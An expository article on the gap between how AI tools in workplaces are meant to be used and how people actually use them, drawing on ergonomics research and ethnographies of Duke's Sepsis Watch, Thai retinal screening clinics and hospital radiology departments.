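# Work as imagined and work as done around AI tools

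## Prescribed work, actual work and the ways people adapt to a tool

Work-as-imagined and work-as-done are terms from ergonomics and safety research. Work-as-imagined is how the people who design, manage or regulate a job picture it, and it appears in procedures, manuals and hazard analyses. Work-as-done is what people actually do in the conditions they face. The terms apply to any job, including the many that now involve AI tools, such as a hospital model that warns when a patient is getting worse, an assistant that writes code, or a chatbot that answers questions about a firm's records.

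Vendors and managers expect operators (anyone who uses an AI tool or acts on its output at work) to treat that output in a certain way, but operators often do something else. They retype inputs, double-check some answers, leave others unread, and do chores that nobody planned for. The terms for these habits come from several fields and overlap.

### Where the distinction comes from

French-speaking ergonomists were the first to distinguish prescribed work from actual work. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces the distinction to a French research centre where psychologists selected adults for training courses. Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, found that the aptitude tests used there did not match real tasks. In their 1955 book *L'analyse du travail*, they separated what a task requires from how workers meet those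 requirements. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) makes the same distinction between the "prescribed task" and the "realized task", and uses "activity" for the behaviour and resources with which an operator gets the work done. Daniellou notes that ergonomists had long contrasted prescribed work with real work before they fully developed the idea that prescription is itself part of real work. For example, a nurse filling in a form that someone else designed has to cope with the form as well as the patient.

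Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, came to a similar view by watching people use a photocopier. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, traces her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* to her doctoral dissertation and a study at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox printed a version of the thesis under the same title (Suchman, 1985). It examines how people used a large copier with a computer-based "expert help system", which was designed on the assumption that users follow plans and that a machine can communicate with them by recognising those plans. From the exchanges between users and copier, Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was both a resource for its designers and its basic limitation.

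She argues that plans stated in advance are necessarily vague, because nobody can foresee the situation in which they will have to act. When people reconstruct a plan afterwards, they leave out the improvising, so the action looks as though it had followed the plan. Records can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to study work, by making a shift look more orderly than it was.

The modern terms spread through resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, formed in the 2000s, on how organisations keep working under changing conditions. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, credits the idea to Ombredane and Faverge. His definition of work-as-imagined is wider than the one above because it includes people's plans for their own day. Those plans cause little trouble because someone who sees the morning's plan failing can change the plan, or the work, on the spot.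 Other people's work is much harder to imagine because it is done at another time and place, and the person imagining it has late, partly obsolete information and few chances to learn of a mistake. A vendor's staff face this difficulty when they write instructions for a hospital they have never visited.

In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) make the stronger claim that work usually goes right because people adjust what they do to the conditions. They point out that if one operation in 10,000 fails, safety staff study that failure and learn next to nothing about the other 9,999. This is a good reason to look at ordinary work, but it doesn't show how many of the 9,999 went right because somebody adjusted something.

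### Why the two always differ

Every procedure assumes certain conditions, such as enough staff, equipment that works, and patients or customers of the expected kind. Hollnagel calls these imagined conditions the "World-as-Imagined". Makers of computer chips and medicines come close to achieving them, because small discrepancies are so expensive that it pays to control the conditions. Most industries can't, and Hollnagel doubts that they should want to. He holds that nobody can prescribe work exactly, in principle or in practice. A longer procedure covers more cases but still relies on assumptions about the conditions.

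Even where a procedure covers the case, work varies because people and circumstances do. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that strategies differ between operators and in the same operator from one occasion to the next, that the environment fluctuates, and that random events call for responses outside the procedure. Its best example is a 1972 study by Sperandio of air traffic controllers, who changed their strategies markedly as traffic grew, although their task stayed the same. Sperandio interpreted this as an effort to simplify the work and keep the load acceptable while still meeting the task's requirements.

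Goals can also conflict. Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, describes the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people must balance reaching a goal with as few resources as possible against making sure that the conditions for success hold. People who favour efficiency too much may take the wrong action for want of analysis, while those who favour thoroughness too much may take the right one too late. Shortage of time forces this choice, but so do pressure from colleagues, the wish to keep something in reserve, and organisations that list "safety first" among their priorities while expecting everyone to be ready on time. On a bad night, a nurse who is required to assess every alert fully within fifteen minutes has to choose between meeting the time limit and completing the assessment.

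A gap between work as imagined and work as done is not in itself an error. Managers in the tradition of Taylor's "scientific management", and in some modern quality programmes, have assumed that the planned method was correct and that any other was less effective. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the two concepts to compare expected with actual work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. Hollnagel wants managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than simply rewrite each procedure to match current practice, which will have changed again by the time they finish. A particular departure from the plan may still be dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether adaptation generally keeps work safe or gradually makes it less safe.

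### Names for what people do

The best-known term is workaround. Les Gasser, who studied computing in organisations, defined working around in 1986 as "intentionally using computing in ways for which it was not designed", or avoiding the computer and doing the work by other means. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) quotes this and broadens it to include workarounds that don't involve a computer. It defines a workaround as a change people make to an existing way of working to overcome or bypass something they see as keeping them from a goal. The obstacle may be a broken machine, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or only the worker's own.

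Alter's definition excludes mistakes and lapses of attention, because people don't make them to get past an obstacle. It doesn't require good intentions or good results. In one of his examples, the ordering software in nursing homes blocked excessive doses of medicine. Staff entered the same medicine several times until the entries added up to the full order, although they could have discussed the dose with the pharmacist or the physician.

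Gasser's wording fits a tool with a definite purpose, but it fits a general chatbot less well because the designers left most of its uses open. For such tools, the obstacle a user faces is a better guide to what counts as a workaround than the design is. A definition that covers both kinds of tool is a way of getting work done that departs from the intended use of a tool or procedure because something blocks that use.

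People resort to workarounds readily. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025) asked 15 participants to enter prepared records into three simple applications, and designed 675 of the records not to fit the forms. Participants attempted a workaround for all but 22 of these. Most often they altered the data to suit the form or gave a field a meaning its designers had not intended. Nearly all the participants had a background in computer science, and people in an experiment may try harder than tired clerks, so the rate won't carry over to a workplace. In a workplace, too, many such entries probably pass as normal data.

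An informal check is a test of a tool's output that no procedure requires and no record shows. Operators made such checks on machinery long before AI. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a study by De Keyser and Housiaux of start-ups at a thermoelectric plant, some run by engineers and some by operators. The operators knew less theory and sometimes misunderstood how the variables were linked, but they watched more variables and verified the process more often. The two groups performed about equally well. The operators' checking seems to have made up for what they did not know, though a comparison of two groups at one plant can only suggest this.

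Selective non-use means not using a tool, or not reading its output, in some cases while using it in others. An override is a recorded decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. The record distinguishes overrides from the other habits and makes them far easier to count.

Articulation work is the coordinating, scheduling and adjusting that lets separate tasks fit together. The sociologist Anselm Strauss described it in 1985 as "the meshing of the often numerous tasks" that make up a whole course of work. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, quote him to explain a case at a university where staff were to use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to ask questions about a log of staff development spending. The log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. One of the researchers, who worked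 on the project, wrote a script that joined and summarised the data into files small enough for the assistant.

The script was a workaround and the reshaping of the data was articulation work, so both terms can apply to the same episode. Lee and colleagues count the bargaining with managers as a larger part of the hidden labour than the programming. This account comes from a participant who had a side in the quarrel, and the managers might describe it differently.

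Repair work is articulation work that mends the routines and relationships a new tool has disrupted. Much of it is conversation, and it seldom appears in job descriptions.

### An invented ward

Imagine a hospital ward with twenty-eight beds. At night it has two nurses and a charge nurse, who runs the shift. Once an hour a model estimates each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. When an estimate passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone and recommends a call to the rapid-response team, a group of intensive-care staff who come to the bedside. Work-as-imagined for this tool sits in four places:

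- The instructions for use, in which the vendor sets out which patients the model suits, what data it needs, and what a nurse must do after an alert: assess the patient within fifteen minutes and enter new observations.
- The training material, a twenty-minute online course in which a nurse with nothing else to do receives one alert at a time.
- The hazard log, a register where the hospital lists ways in which the tool could contribute to harm, with a control against each. Beside "false alarm" someone has entered "nurse assesses patient".
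- The oversight policy, in which managers undertake that a clinician will review every alert and take the final decision, and that an auditor will look at overrides each month.

At two in the morning, five alerts arrive at once, one of them about a man in pain. The software won't open his drug chart until the nurse enters new observations, and the only working blood-pressure monitor is at the far end of the ward. She retypes his one o'clock readings, opens the chart, gives him his painkiller and takes real readings twenty minutes later. This is a workaround by both Gasser's and Alter's definitions, and it means the model's next estimate will use hour-old readings.

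Another alert follows a sharp drop in a woman's oxygen reading. Before calling anyone, the nurse looks at the probe on her finger, finds it half off, and asks her how she feels. No procedure requires this informal check. Two more alerts concern patients in the last days of life, whose scores have been high all week. In a case of selective non-use, the night staff have stopped opening alerts for dying patients but still open everyone else's. For the fifth patient, the doctor on duty reads the recommendation, judges that the man's breathing is normal for his lung disease, and records an override by entering "do not escalate" with a reason.

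The charge nurse, meanwhile, has moved the two o'clock round to half past two so that it no longer clashes with the hourly alerts. She phones the laboratory to hurry the blood results that the model needs, and she decides who carries which phone. All this is articulation work. She also does repair work. Before the model came, nurses took their worries to the ward doctor, who decided whether to call the team. Nurses now go straight to the team when they get an alert, and the doctor has complained of being the last to hear, so the charge nurse has begun to ring him first.

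The auditor will find one override with its reason, two unopened alerts, and a set of observations that were recorded on time but that nobody took. The loose probe and the telephone calls do not appear in the data.

### What an AI tool adds

Much of what happened that night could have happened with an infusion pump or a booking system. AI tools differ from most older equipment in degree, and some simple models hardly differ.

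The errors of AI tools are harder to predict. A nurse can learn that a certain pump jams when the tube kinks, but a model trained on past records may fail on patients who seem ordinary to her, so a run of good alerts is a weak guide to the next one. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input, and significantly worse when it was in the middle. A person checking the answer would have no particular reason to look more closely at the middle of the input.

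The reasons for an output are also often unavailable. With an older paper score, which adds up points for pulse, breathing and temperature, a nurse can redo the sum and see which reading raised it. Many learned models give her a number without a calculation she can follow. Suchman had already listed internal opacity among the properties of computers that lead people to think of themselves as interacting with them. But people had written the rules of a help system like the copier's and could look them up. The maker of a learned model may be unable to tell a nurse why a particular patient set off an alert. She can't review the model's reasoning, so she has to examine the patient.

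The tool's behaviour can also change while the job around it stays the same. Some vendors freeze a model once it is in use; others retrain or replace it. Suppose the ward's vendor retrains the model so that it no longer raises alerts for patients merely because they are dying. An alert for one of them may now point to something treatable, such as an infection causing distress. The night staff learned from the old version to leave these alerts unread, and they still do. The online course still shows the old screens.

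## Hospital ethnographies of the work that keeps AI tools running

The ward in the example above is invented, but Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has run a similar setup. In November 2018 its emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had followed the project since before the launch. She used ethnography, which involves watching people at work and asking them about it over a long period. This method can reveal habits that hospital records don't capture, such as how a nurse decides when to phone a doctor.

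### The plan for Sepsis Watch

Sepsis can destroy organs within hours, and early treatment saves lives, but no single test confirms the diagnosis. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, quotes a clinician who said that diagnosis often came down to "gut instinct". Treatment is more settled, and US hospitals have to report how often they complete a "bundle" of steps, including taking blood cultures, measuring lactate in the blood and giving antibiotics, all within three hours.

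Every hour, the model estimates each adult patient's chance of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Duke Health, the hospital's health system, says the model uses 86 variables, including vital signs, test results and medical history. A separate set of rules runs every five minutes to find patients who already meet the criteria.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), written by the team that built the tool, describes the planned chain of work. A tablet shows every patient in the emergency department as a coloured card, red for a sepsis risk above 60% and black for a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis. A rapid-response nurse watches the tablet from elsewhere in the building and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about each red or black card. If the doctor agrees that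 the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment page and tracks the treatment bundle until staff have completed it. Otherwise, she moves the card to a page of screened patients. She may not diagnose or treat sepsis herself, and the doctor never sees the tablet.

In a six-month test on emergency visits, the model scored 0.943 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Most emergency patients don't have sepsis, so even a good ranking produces many false warnings. At the 60% threshold, only one warning in five was right. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that about 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. The plan therefore called for about 21 conversations a day, including five or six about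 patients who would not develop sepsis.

The team added a nurse to the process because an earlier warning system at Duke had worn its users out. That system showed a message more than 100 times a day for some patients. The team reports that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, while Elish reports that nurses dismissed 63.4%. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse would screen the alerts so that doctors had fewer to deal with, but the instructions also required her to call about every red and black card, which left her nothing to screen out. Work-as-imagined was contradictory before anyone had used the tool, and the nurses had to resolve the contradiction in practice.

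### What the nurses did

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years and published *Repairing Innovation* in 2020. Their fieldwork included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish had independent funding, but she also wrote a paper with the team that built the tool, so she was close to the people whose work she assessed. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, who all worked at Duke, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The doctors' complaints still come through clearly, and the two accounts agree on most of what the nurses did.

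The nurses opened the patient's chart before phoning, a step the designers had not planned. One nurse described looking at the complaint, the past history, the laboratory values and the medicines, and above all at the notes that emergency staff were writing. She was preparing for the doctor's questions, and another interviewee called it "due diligence". Reading the chart also gave her a chance to notice that a warning made no sense. Sendak and colleagues believe that clinicians trusted the model too much early in the pilot and corrected this with experience. Regular chart reading could plausibly explain that correction. By the time Sandhu and colleagues described the workflow in 2020, chart review had become one of its official steps, so a reader who knew only that description would credit the designers with it.

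The nurses also felt uneasy about calling a doctor when a patient had just arrived and the chart was nearly empty, so they often waited for more results. This is understandable, since the doctor might ask why a nurse was calling when she had only a number to offer. But the model's main attraction was that it could detect sepsis hours before a clinical diagnosis, and each wait shortened that lead, though neither study measured by how much.

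The nurses also timed their calls to suit the doctors. Data & Society's *disruption and repair*, an introduction to a talk about the research, mentions that nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, an article from about two years after the launch that another outlet reprinted in 2023, the journalist Karen Hao reports that the nurses decided to call only once a day, at a quiet time, and discuss several high-risk patients in that call.

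The nurses can hardly have relied on one daily call alone. In the six months before the launch, the median emergency department stay for a patient with sepsis was under twelve hours, so many patients would have left before a daily call. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that calls came at random times and that each one disrupted his work. Perhaps the nurses called each doctor once a day, or only some of them bundled their calls, or the habit began after the interviews. Bundling spares the doctor interruptions, but a patient whose card turns red just after the call may have to wait. This is an example of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, and the available evidence doesn't show which patients, if any, were harmed by the delay.

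Then the nurse had to put the score into words for the doctor. The model gives no reasons for its scores, and its designers made no deliberate effort to supply any. One nurse told the interviewers how she usually opens. She gives her name, asks how the doctor is, and says that the patient has come up as high risk. She then mentions the cough that brought him in and the tests and antibiotics he has already had, details from the chart which show that this is not, as she put it, a "cold call". She ends by asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?", which leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

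Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output needs no explanation but a clinical decision does, and that someone has to work to get from one to the other. They don't discuss the risk that a false warning may sound better founded after the nurse has prepared the call than it did as a bare number. Her reasons are not the model's, but come from things she found in the chart that would make sepsis plausible, and emergency department charts often contain such things.

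Sometimes the model added little because its inputs include steps that staff take when they already suspect infection, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics. A doctor told Sandhu's team that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he could expect a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. He had already considered infection and decided he was not worried enough to start the full bundle, so the nurse was calling about a suspicion he already had.

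Rank made all this harder. Nurses in most hospitals don't call senior doctors in another department to suggest a diagnosis, and the two groups at Duke barely knew each other. Hao quotes one nurse's first reaction: "Are you kidding me? We are going to call ED [emergency department] attendings?" In the first weeks, some doctors asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They feared a lawsuit if they declined to treat a patient who then became septic. Nurses asked the doctors how they were, partly to judge their mood, and phrased suggestions as questions. One nurse told the interviewers that saying outright that a patient needed antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", since the doctors didn't know who she was. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues.

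The calls did not always get through. If a doctor was trying to resuscitate someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two to reach him. Once he agreed to treat the patient, she still had to make sure the treatment happened. At first, she was supposed to send reminders through the charge nurse managing new arrivals, who would pass them on to the bedside nurse. The team soon had the nurses call the bedside nurse directly. The nurses also began using a standard paper form alongside the tablet. The second version of the app, released in January 2019, allowed longer comments and comments on every patient, and showed which tests and drugs staff had ordered as well as which they had completed. The designers had learned from the nurses' workaround, but they did not try to get rid of the paper.

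### Who bears the cost

Elish and Watkins call these practices repair work, because the tool had disrupted the accepted order of who tells what to whom and the nurses restored it with each call. In a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Royer (2020) notes that the tool may have given doctors more time while giving nurses more duties. The nurses did this work on paid shifts, so it was "unpaid" only in the sense that no one has described any extra pay or credit for it. One nurse held the tablet for twelve hours while keeping her other duties throughout the hospital. The work also included emotional labour, managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of the job. For example, a nurse who has just faced irritation over a false warning has to sound friendly when she calls about the next one.

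Sendak and colleagues interpret the same facts more favorably. In their view, the nurses gained new expertise by learning to judge sepsis remotely, using digital records. Both descriptions can be true, and neither study followed the nurses long enough to find out whether the skill led to better jobs or only to more calls.

The hospital's own figures left out most of this work. The committee that oversaw Sepsis Watch chose eight measures for its weekly reports. Four covered the number of patients on the tablet's pages and the time they spent on the first page, and the other four covered the bundle. None counted calls, repeat calls or charts read. The time on the first page would have grown when a nurse waited for results, when she waited to discuss several patients in one conversation, and when the doctor was busy in the resuscitation room. A manager would have seen a delay in all three cases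 but not the reason for it.

The implementation report estimates that the work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working for a year. The estimate leaves out graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows, and it gives no separate number for the nurses' calls. In the last four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between nurses and doctors. A hospital that buys a similar model and budgets only for the software and a training course will lack most of this labour. The work will then fall on whoever has to make the calls, or it will not get done. Data & Society, the institute that published Elish and Watkins's report, also concludes that people value building AI systems, which is "typically elite and masculine" work, far more than the daily work of making them function.

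### Retinal screening in Thailand

Nurses at Duke did their extra work in a wealthy research hospital that had built its own tool. Beede and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, studied a tool that Google had brought to clinics with far fewer resources. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes interviews and observation at eleven clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses at these clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model was meant to give a result within minutes, while the patient was still there.

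The designers made the model reject poor-quality pictures to avoid wrong answers. This control was sensible in principle, but most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly for photography, and nurses had long queues to get through. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. A patient whose picture failed was required to see an eye specialist, usually in another place on another day. That trip is a heavy burden for someone who has no car or loses a day's pay by going.

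Nurses could often read the rejected pictures themselves and thought some of the referral trips were pointless. They retook photographs and sometimes tried to edit them so that the system would accept them. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, to spare them a journey they might not need. This is an unusual form of selective non-use, because the nurse decides before the tool has any data on the patient. The rejection rate then covers only patients who joined, and a designer who relied on it would miss those who stayed out because of the referral rule.

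Poor internet connections also caused delays, however accurate the model was on a good photograph. The pictures had to be uploaded to a remote server, so queues grew where the internet was slow. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

Repair work at Duke helped the tool reach patients, while some nurses in the Thai study protected patients from the tool's rules. Managers who looked only at usage would have counted the Duke nurses as successes and those Thai nurses as an obstacle. Whether the Thai nurses were right depends on how many of the people they dissuaded had eye disease, which observation in the clinic could not show.

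### When an alert becomes an order

Newer accounts from American hospitals suggest that the people and protocols around an alert matter at least as much as the model. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published early in 2026, describes what happened some years earlier when an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived in the emergency department where Adam Hart worked as a nurse, in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and a large volume of fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

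At Duke, the nurse called a doctor, who had to confirm sepsis before treatment began. In Hart's department, the alert triggered a protocol that led to an instruction, and a doctor became involved only because he happened to be within earshot. The chart would probably show an order for dopamine and perhaps the original alert, but not the nurse's refusal.

The story is Hart's own account of an event some years old, the hospital would not comment, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6873*, which seems to concern the same event, describes the alert as only "purportedly" AI-generated. A simple rule based on blood pressure could have set off the same chain of events. The danger Hart saw came from a protocol that turned a warning into a treatment without a step for checking whether there were reasons against treating.

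The same article describes cases in which extra work did not make up for a tool's faults. In 2023 UC Davis Health tried out BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said she often followed vague alarms that led nowhere. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, saying it offered no clear advantage over the hospital's existing monitors. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, the nurse Elven Mitchell estimated from memory that roughly half the alarms from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to assess each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. The hospital says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

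Reported time savings can also leave out the work of checking the tool. Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure, and the director of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse with 37 years at the hospital told the city council that nurses still had to check the agent's work. If the 200 hours count only the time nurses no longer spend on calls, the time spent checking should be subtracted, but the article gives no figure for it.

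These are a reporter's interviews, and several of the people quoted were in dispute with their employers. The interviews also lack the long observation that let Elish compare what nurses told her with what they did. They are useful here because they cover a tool that failed. Hospitals are more likely to host a researcher for two years when they are proud of a project, so the ethnographies may overstate how often repair work succeeds.

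### What Duke has published on results

There is good evidence that staff at Duke adopted Sepsis Watch. Nurses used it continuously throughout the six-month pilot, and the system was available 99.34% of the time. In June 2019 Duke extended it to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals, and a month later licensed the model to a company. These outcomes suggest that staff kept answering the phone.

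There is much less evidence on patients. The implementation report presents no data on clinical effect, only figures from before the launch. Among 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, 51% had received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and about 9% died in hospital. The researchers planned to compare these figures with later ones. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the study as completed.

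In the meantime, stronger claims have circulated. Relying on accounts from managers and clinicians, Hao wrote that deaths from sepsis had fallen dramatically. Hao expected trial results in 2021.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a literature review from August 2025, mistakenly lists figures from before the launch, including the 62% of patients who got antibiotics in time, as improvements the tool had brought. The review also calls Sepsis Watch "still under evaluation", but it bases that phrase on the 2020 report, so it is weak evidence about what happened later. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a January 2024 study of a different sepsis model, is more telling. It claimed to present, as far as its authors knew, the first evidence linking live use of a deep-learning model to better outcomes for patients with sepsis.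 They would be unlikely to claim this if Duke had already published such a result prominently.

### Would Sepsis Watch have failed without the nurses?

Data & Society calls the nurses' repair work "crucial". In one sense the tool was designed to depend on it, because doctors could not see the tablet and a card could not move to the treatment page until a nurse had spoken to a doctor. If nobody had phoned, the model would have kept producing scores that no doctor saw.

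The more interesting claim is that the calls alone would not have been enough, and that the tool survived because nurses read charts, chose when to call and handled the doctors tactfully. Some evidence supports this. Duke's earlier system sent alerts straight to busy staff, who dismissed most of them, and it failed to improve outcomes. The doctors' remarks about Sepsis Watch show that some of them came close to seeing it as another nuisance. The nurses could also explain how each habit helped. A doctor who hears that the caller has read the chart, for example, has less reason to hang up. Ethnography is good at showing the steps by which a score leads to a decision, and where the process would stall if someone left one out.

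The evidence is much weaker on whether the process would have stalled otherwise. The earlier system had both a cruder model and no nurse between the model and the doctors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Sepsis Watch also had strong support from hospital leaders, thousands of hours of staff time, and doctors and nurses who had helped design it and spoke up for it among their colleagues. Any of these might have kept it going even if the nurses' phone calls had been blunter. The evidence does establish that nurses read charts and delayed calls, but not how often. At the volumes Duke reported, about 26 patients would have called for a conversation during the 30 hours of observation, and some of that time must have been spent on other things. Department leaders invited the fifteen people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed, four of whom had helped develop the program.

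According to Royer, Elish and Watkins wonder whether patients did better because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds, regardless of what the app flagged. One doctor told Sandhu's team that he had become so alert to sepsis that he imagined the nurses upstairs looking down on him and half expected the phone to ring. If this heightened awareness was the main effect, periodic reminder calls from a nurse might have achieved much of the benefit without a model.

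The 2024 study offers a little evidence on the nurses' side. After two emergency departments introduced the model, bundle compliance rose by 5 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling the doctor of their concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This fits the view that the human message matters. But nurses are more likely to speak up about patients who look ill, and doctors treat such patients faster anyway. A before-and-after comparison can't remove this selection effect.

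To settle the matter, a hospital system would have to compare departments where nurses relay the alerts to doctors, departments where the alerts go straight to doctors, and departments where nurses call doctors about sepsis without any model. Duke's team considered randomizing patients but decided against it, partly because the same small group of trained nurses would have looked after both halves of the trial and would probably have applied what they learned in one half to patients in the other.

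## Ethnographies of informal checks and selective non-use among professionals

At Duke, nurses acted as go-betweens for the model and the doctor who made the decision, but most professionals who work with AI have no one in that role. A radiologist or a social worker gets the tool's output directly and decides how seriously to take it, often within seconds and without telling anyone. The best evidence on these private decisions comes from researchers who sat beside people while they worked.

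### Three radiology departments

The most detailed study is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). Over ten months in 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. The study covered 40 radiologists in three departments, each with its own AI tool. Chest radiologists used theirs to look for lung cancer, breast radiologists to look for breast cancer, and pediatric radiologists to estimate bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone to a slow-growing child.

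All three tools relied on neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's. They all looked, so a usage log would have shown near-complete adoption in every department, but only the chest radiologists regularly changed their reports because of the tool's output.

In most of the cases observed, the tool and the radiologist disagreed. In the chest department, the tool had usually circled a spot the radiologist had passed over. A lung scan is a stack of thin cross-sections in which a nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, looks much like a blood vessel cut across. The radiologist went back to the circled spot, scrolled through the slices on either side, changed the contrast to judge its density, and opened earlier scans to see whether it had grown. One radiologist rejected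 one of three marks he had not expected and added the other two to his findings. Another dismissed two marks after recognising them as bits of bone that can look like nodules.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these informal checks, which are not visible in the finished diagnosis, "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists questioned themselves as well as the tool. One said he knew his limitations and thought the extra time worthwhile. Another could not load the tool's results one afternoon. She messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the scan aside while she waited. When she learned that the service was down, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. She explained that it occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and ignored.

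These radiologists mainly checked the cases where they and the tool disagreed. When neither found anything, they felt relieved and moved on, so a nodule that both had missed got no second look.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each case. Their tool marked places on the mammogram without identifying what was wrong, and many of the marks fell on old scars or on calcium deposits that had not changed for years. The radiologists glanced at these and dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also disregarded the tool when it marked nothing, because, as a colleague explained, nobody could cancel a biopsy on that basis. The tool's results could therefore hardly change the report, although some radiologists valued its help in finding tiny deposits in very dense tissue.

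Assessing bone age seemed easier. A radiologist compares one x-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard pictures, one for each year of age. The tool gave its answers in years and months, a precision the radiologists could not match or interpret, and its answers differed from theirs in about two-thirds of cases. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She checked the same x-ray against the same textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her own figure. She had at times wondered whether she was the one who couldn't read bone ages. Unlike the chest radiologists, she had no earlier scans or extra slices that could settle the question. Software could highlight the parts of an x-ray that had most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

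Setting these results aside may have done little harm. In published tests, the tool and radiologists agreed in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal, and two estimates that differ by a year can both fall within the normal range.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people question a tool's results when the tool can settle a real doubt, when they have time, and when they have other evidence to test the result against. This is plausible, but the study can't show which condition matters most. The breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure, but they also thought their tool added little, and the chest radiologists were under strong time pressure too. A hospital could test the effect of time by giving breast radiologists a few more minutes for each disputed case.

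The study also can't show that the chest radiologists diagnosed more accurately, although they felt more certain. Bernstein, a researcher whom AJMC (2026) interviewed, said that radiologists seem to be more accurate overall with AI, but that a mistaken AI result can lead them into an error they would not have made alone.

The study goes too far when it describes the breast and bone-age departments as close to automation. Its reason is that the radiologists there either accepted or ignored the tool's results without relating them to their own judgement. Blind acceptance can fairly be called close to automation, but in nearly all the examples the radiologists ignored the tool and did the job much as they had before, with one more step.

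### In use on paper

People outside hospitals can also open a tool every day and decide as they would have without it. In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compared two very different occupations, web journalism and criminal justice. Newsroom software typically counts each article's readers, while court software typically estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In both settings, she found a gap between the software's intended and actual effects, which she calls "decoupling". Gaskell, in *How we work with algorithms*, quotes her observation that managers often stress how "data-driven" their organisation is, while actual use is more complicated.

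An organisation may want a tool partly to show funders, voters or head office that it works in a modern way. It can show this as soon as the software produces a number for every case, even if the number changes no decisions, and often nobody records whether it does. For example, a court could truthfully report that its staff calculate a risk score for every defendant and put it in the file, while the judge still sets bail as she always has, by reading the charge, the criminal record and the lawyers' arguments.

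Christin names three ways in which journalists and legal professionals limited the effect of algorithms on their daily work. Foot-dragging means using the tool late, half-heartedly or as little as possible. Gaming means adjusting the inputs, or one's own behaviour, to get the desired number. The third is open critique, the only one from which managers can learn what is wrong, because they have to guess at the reason for a late form or a convenient score.

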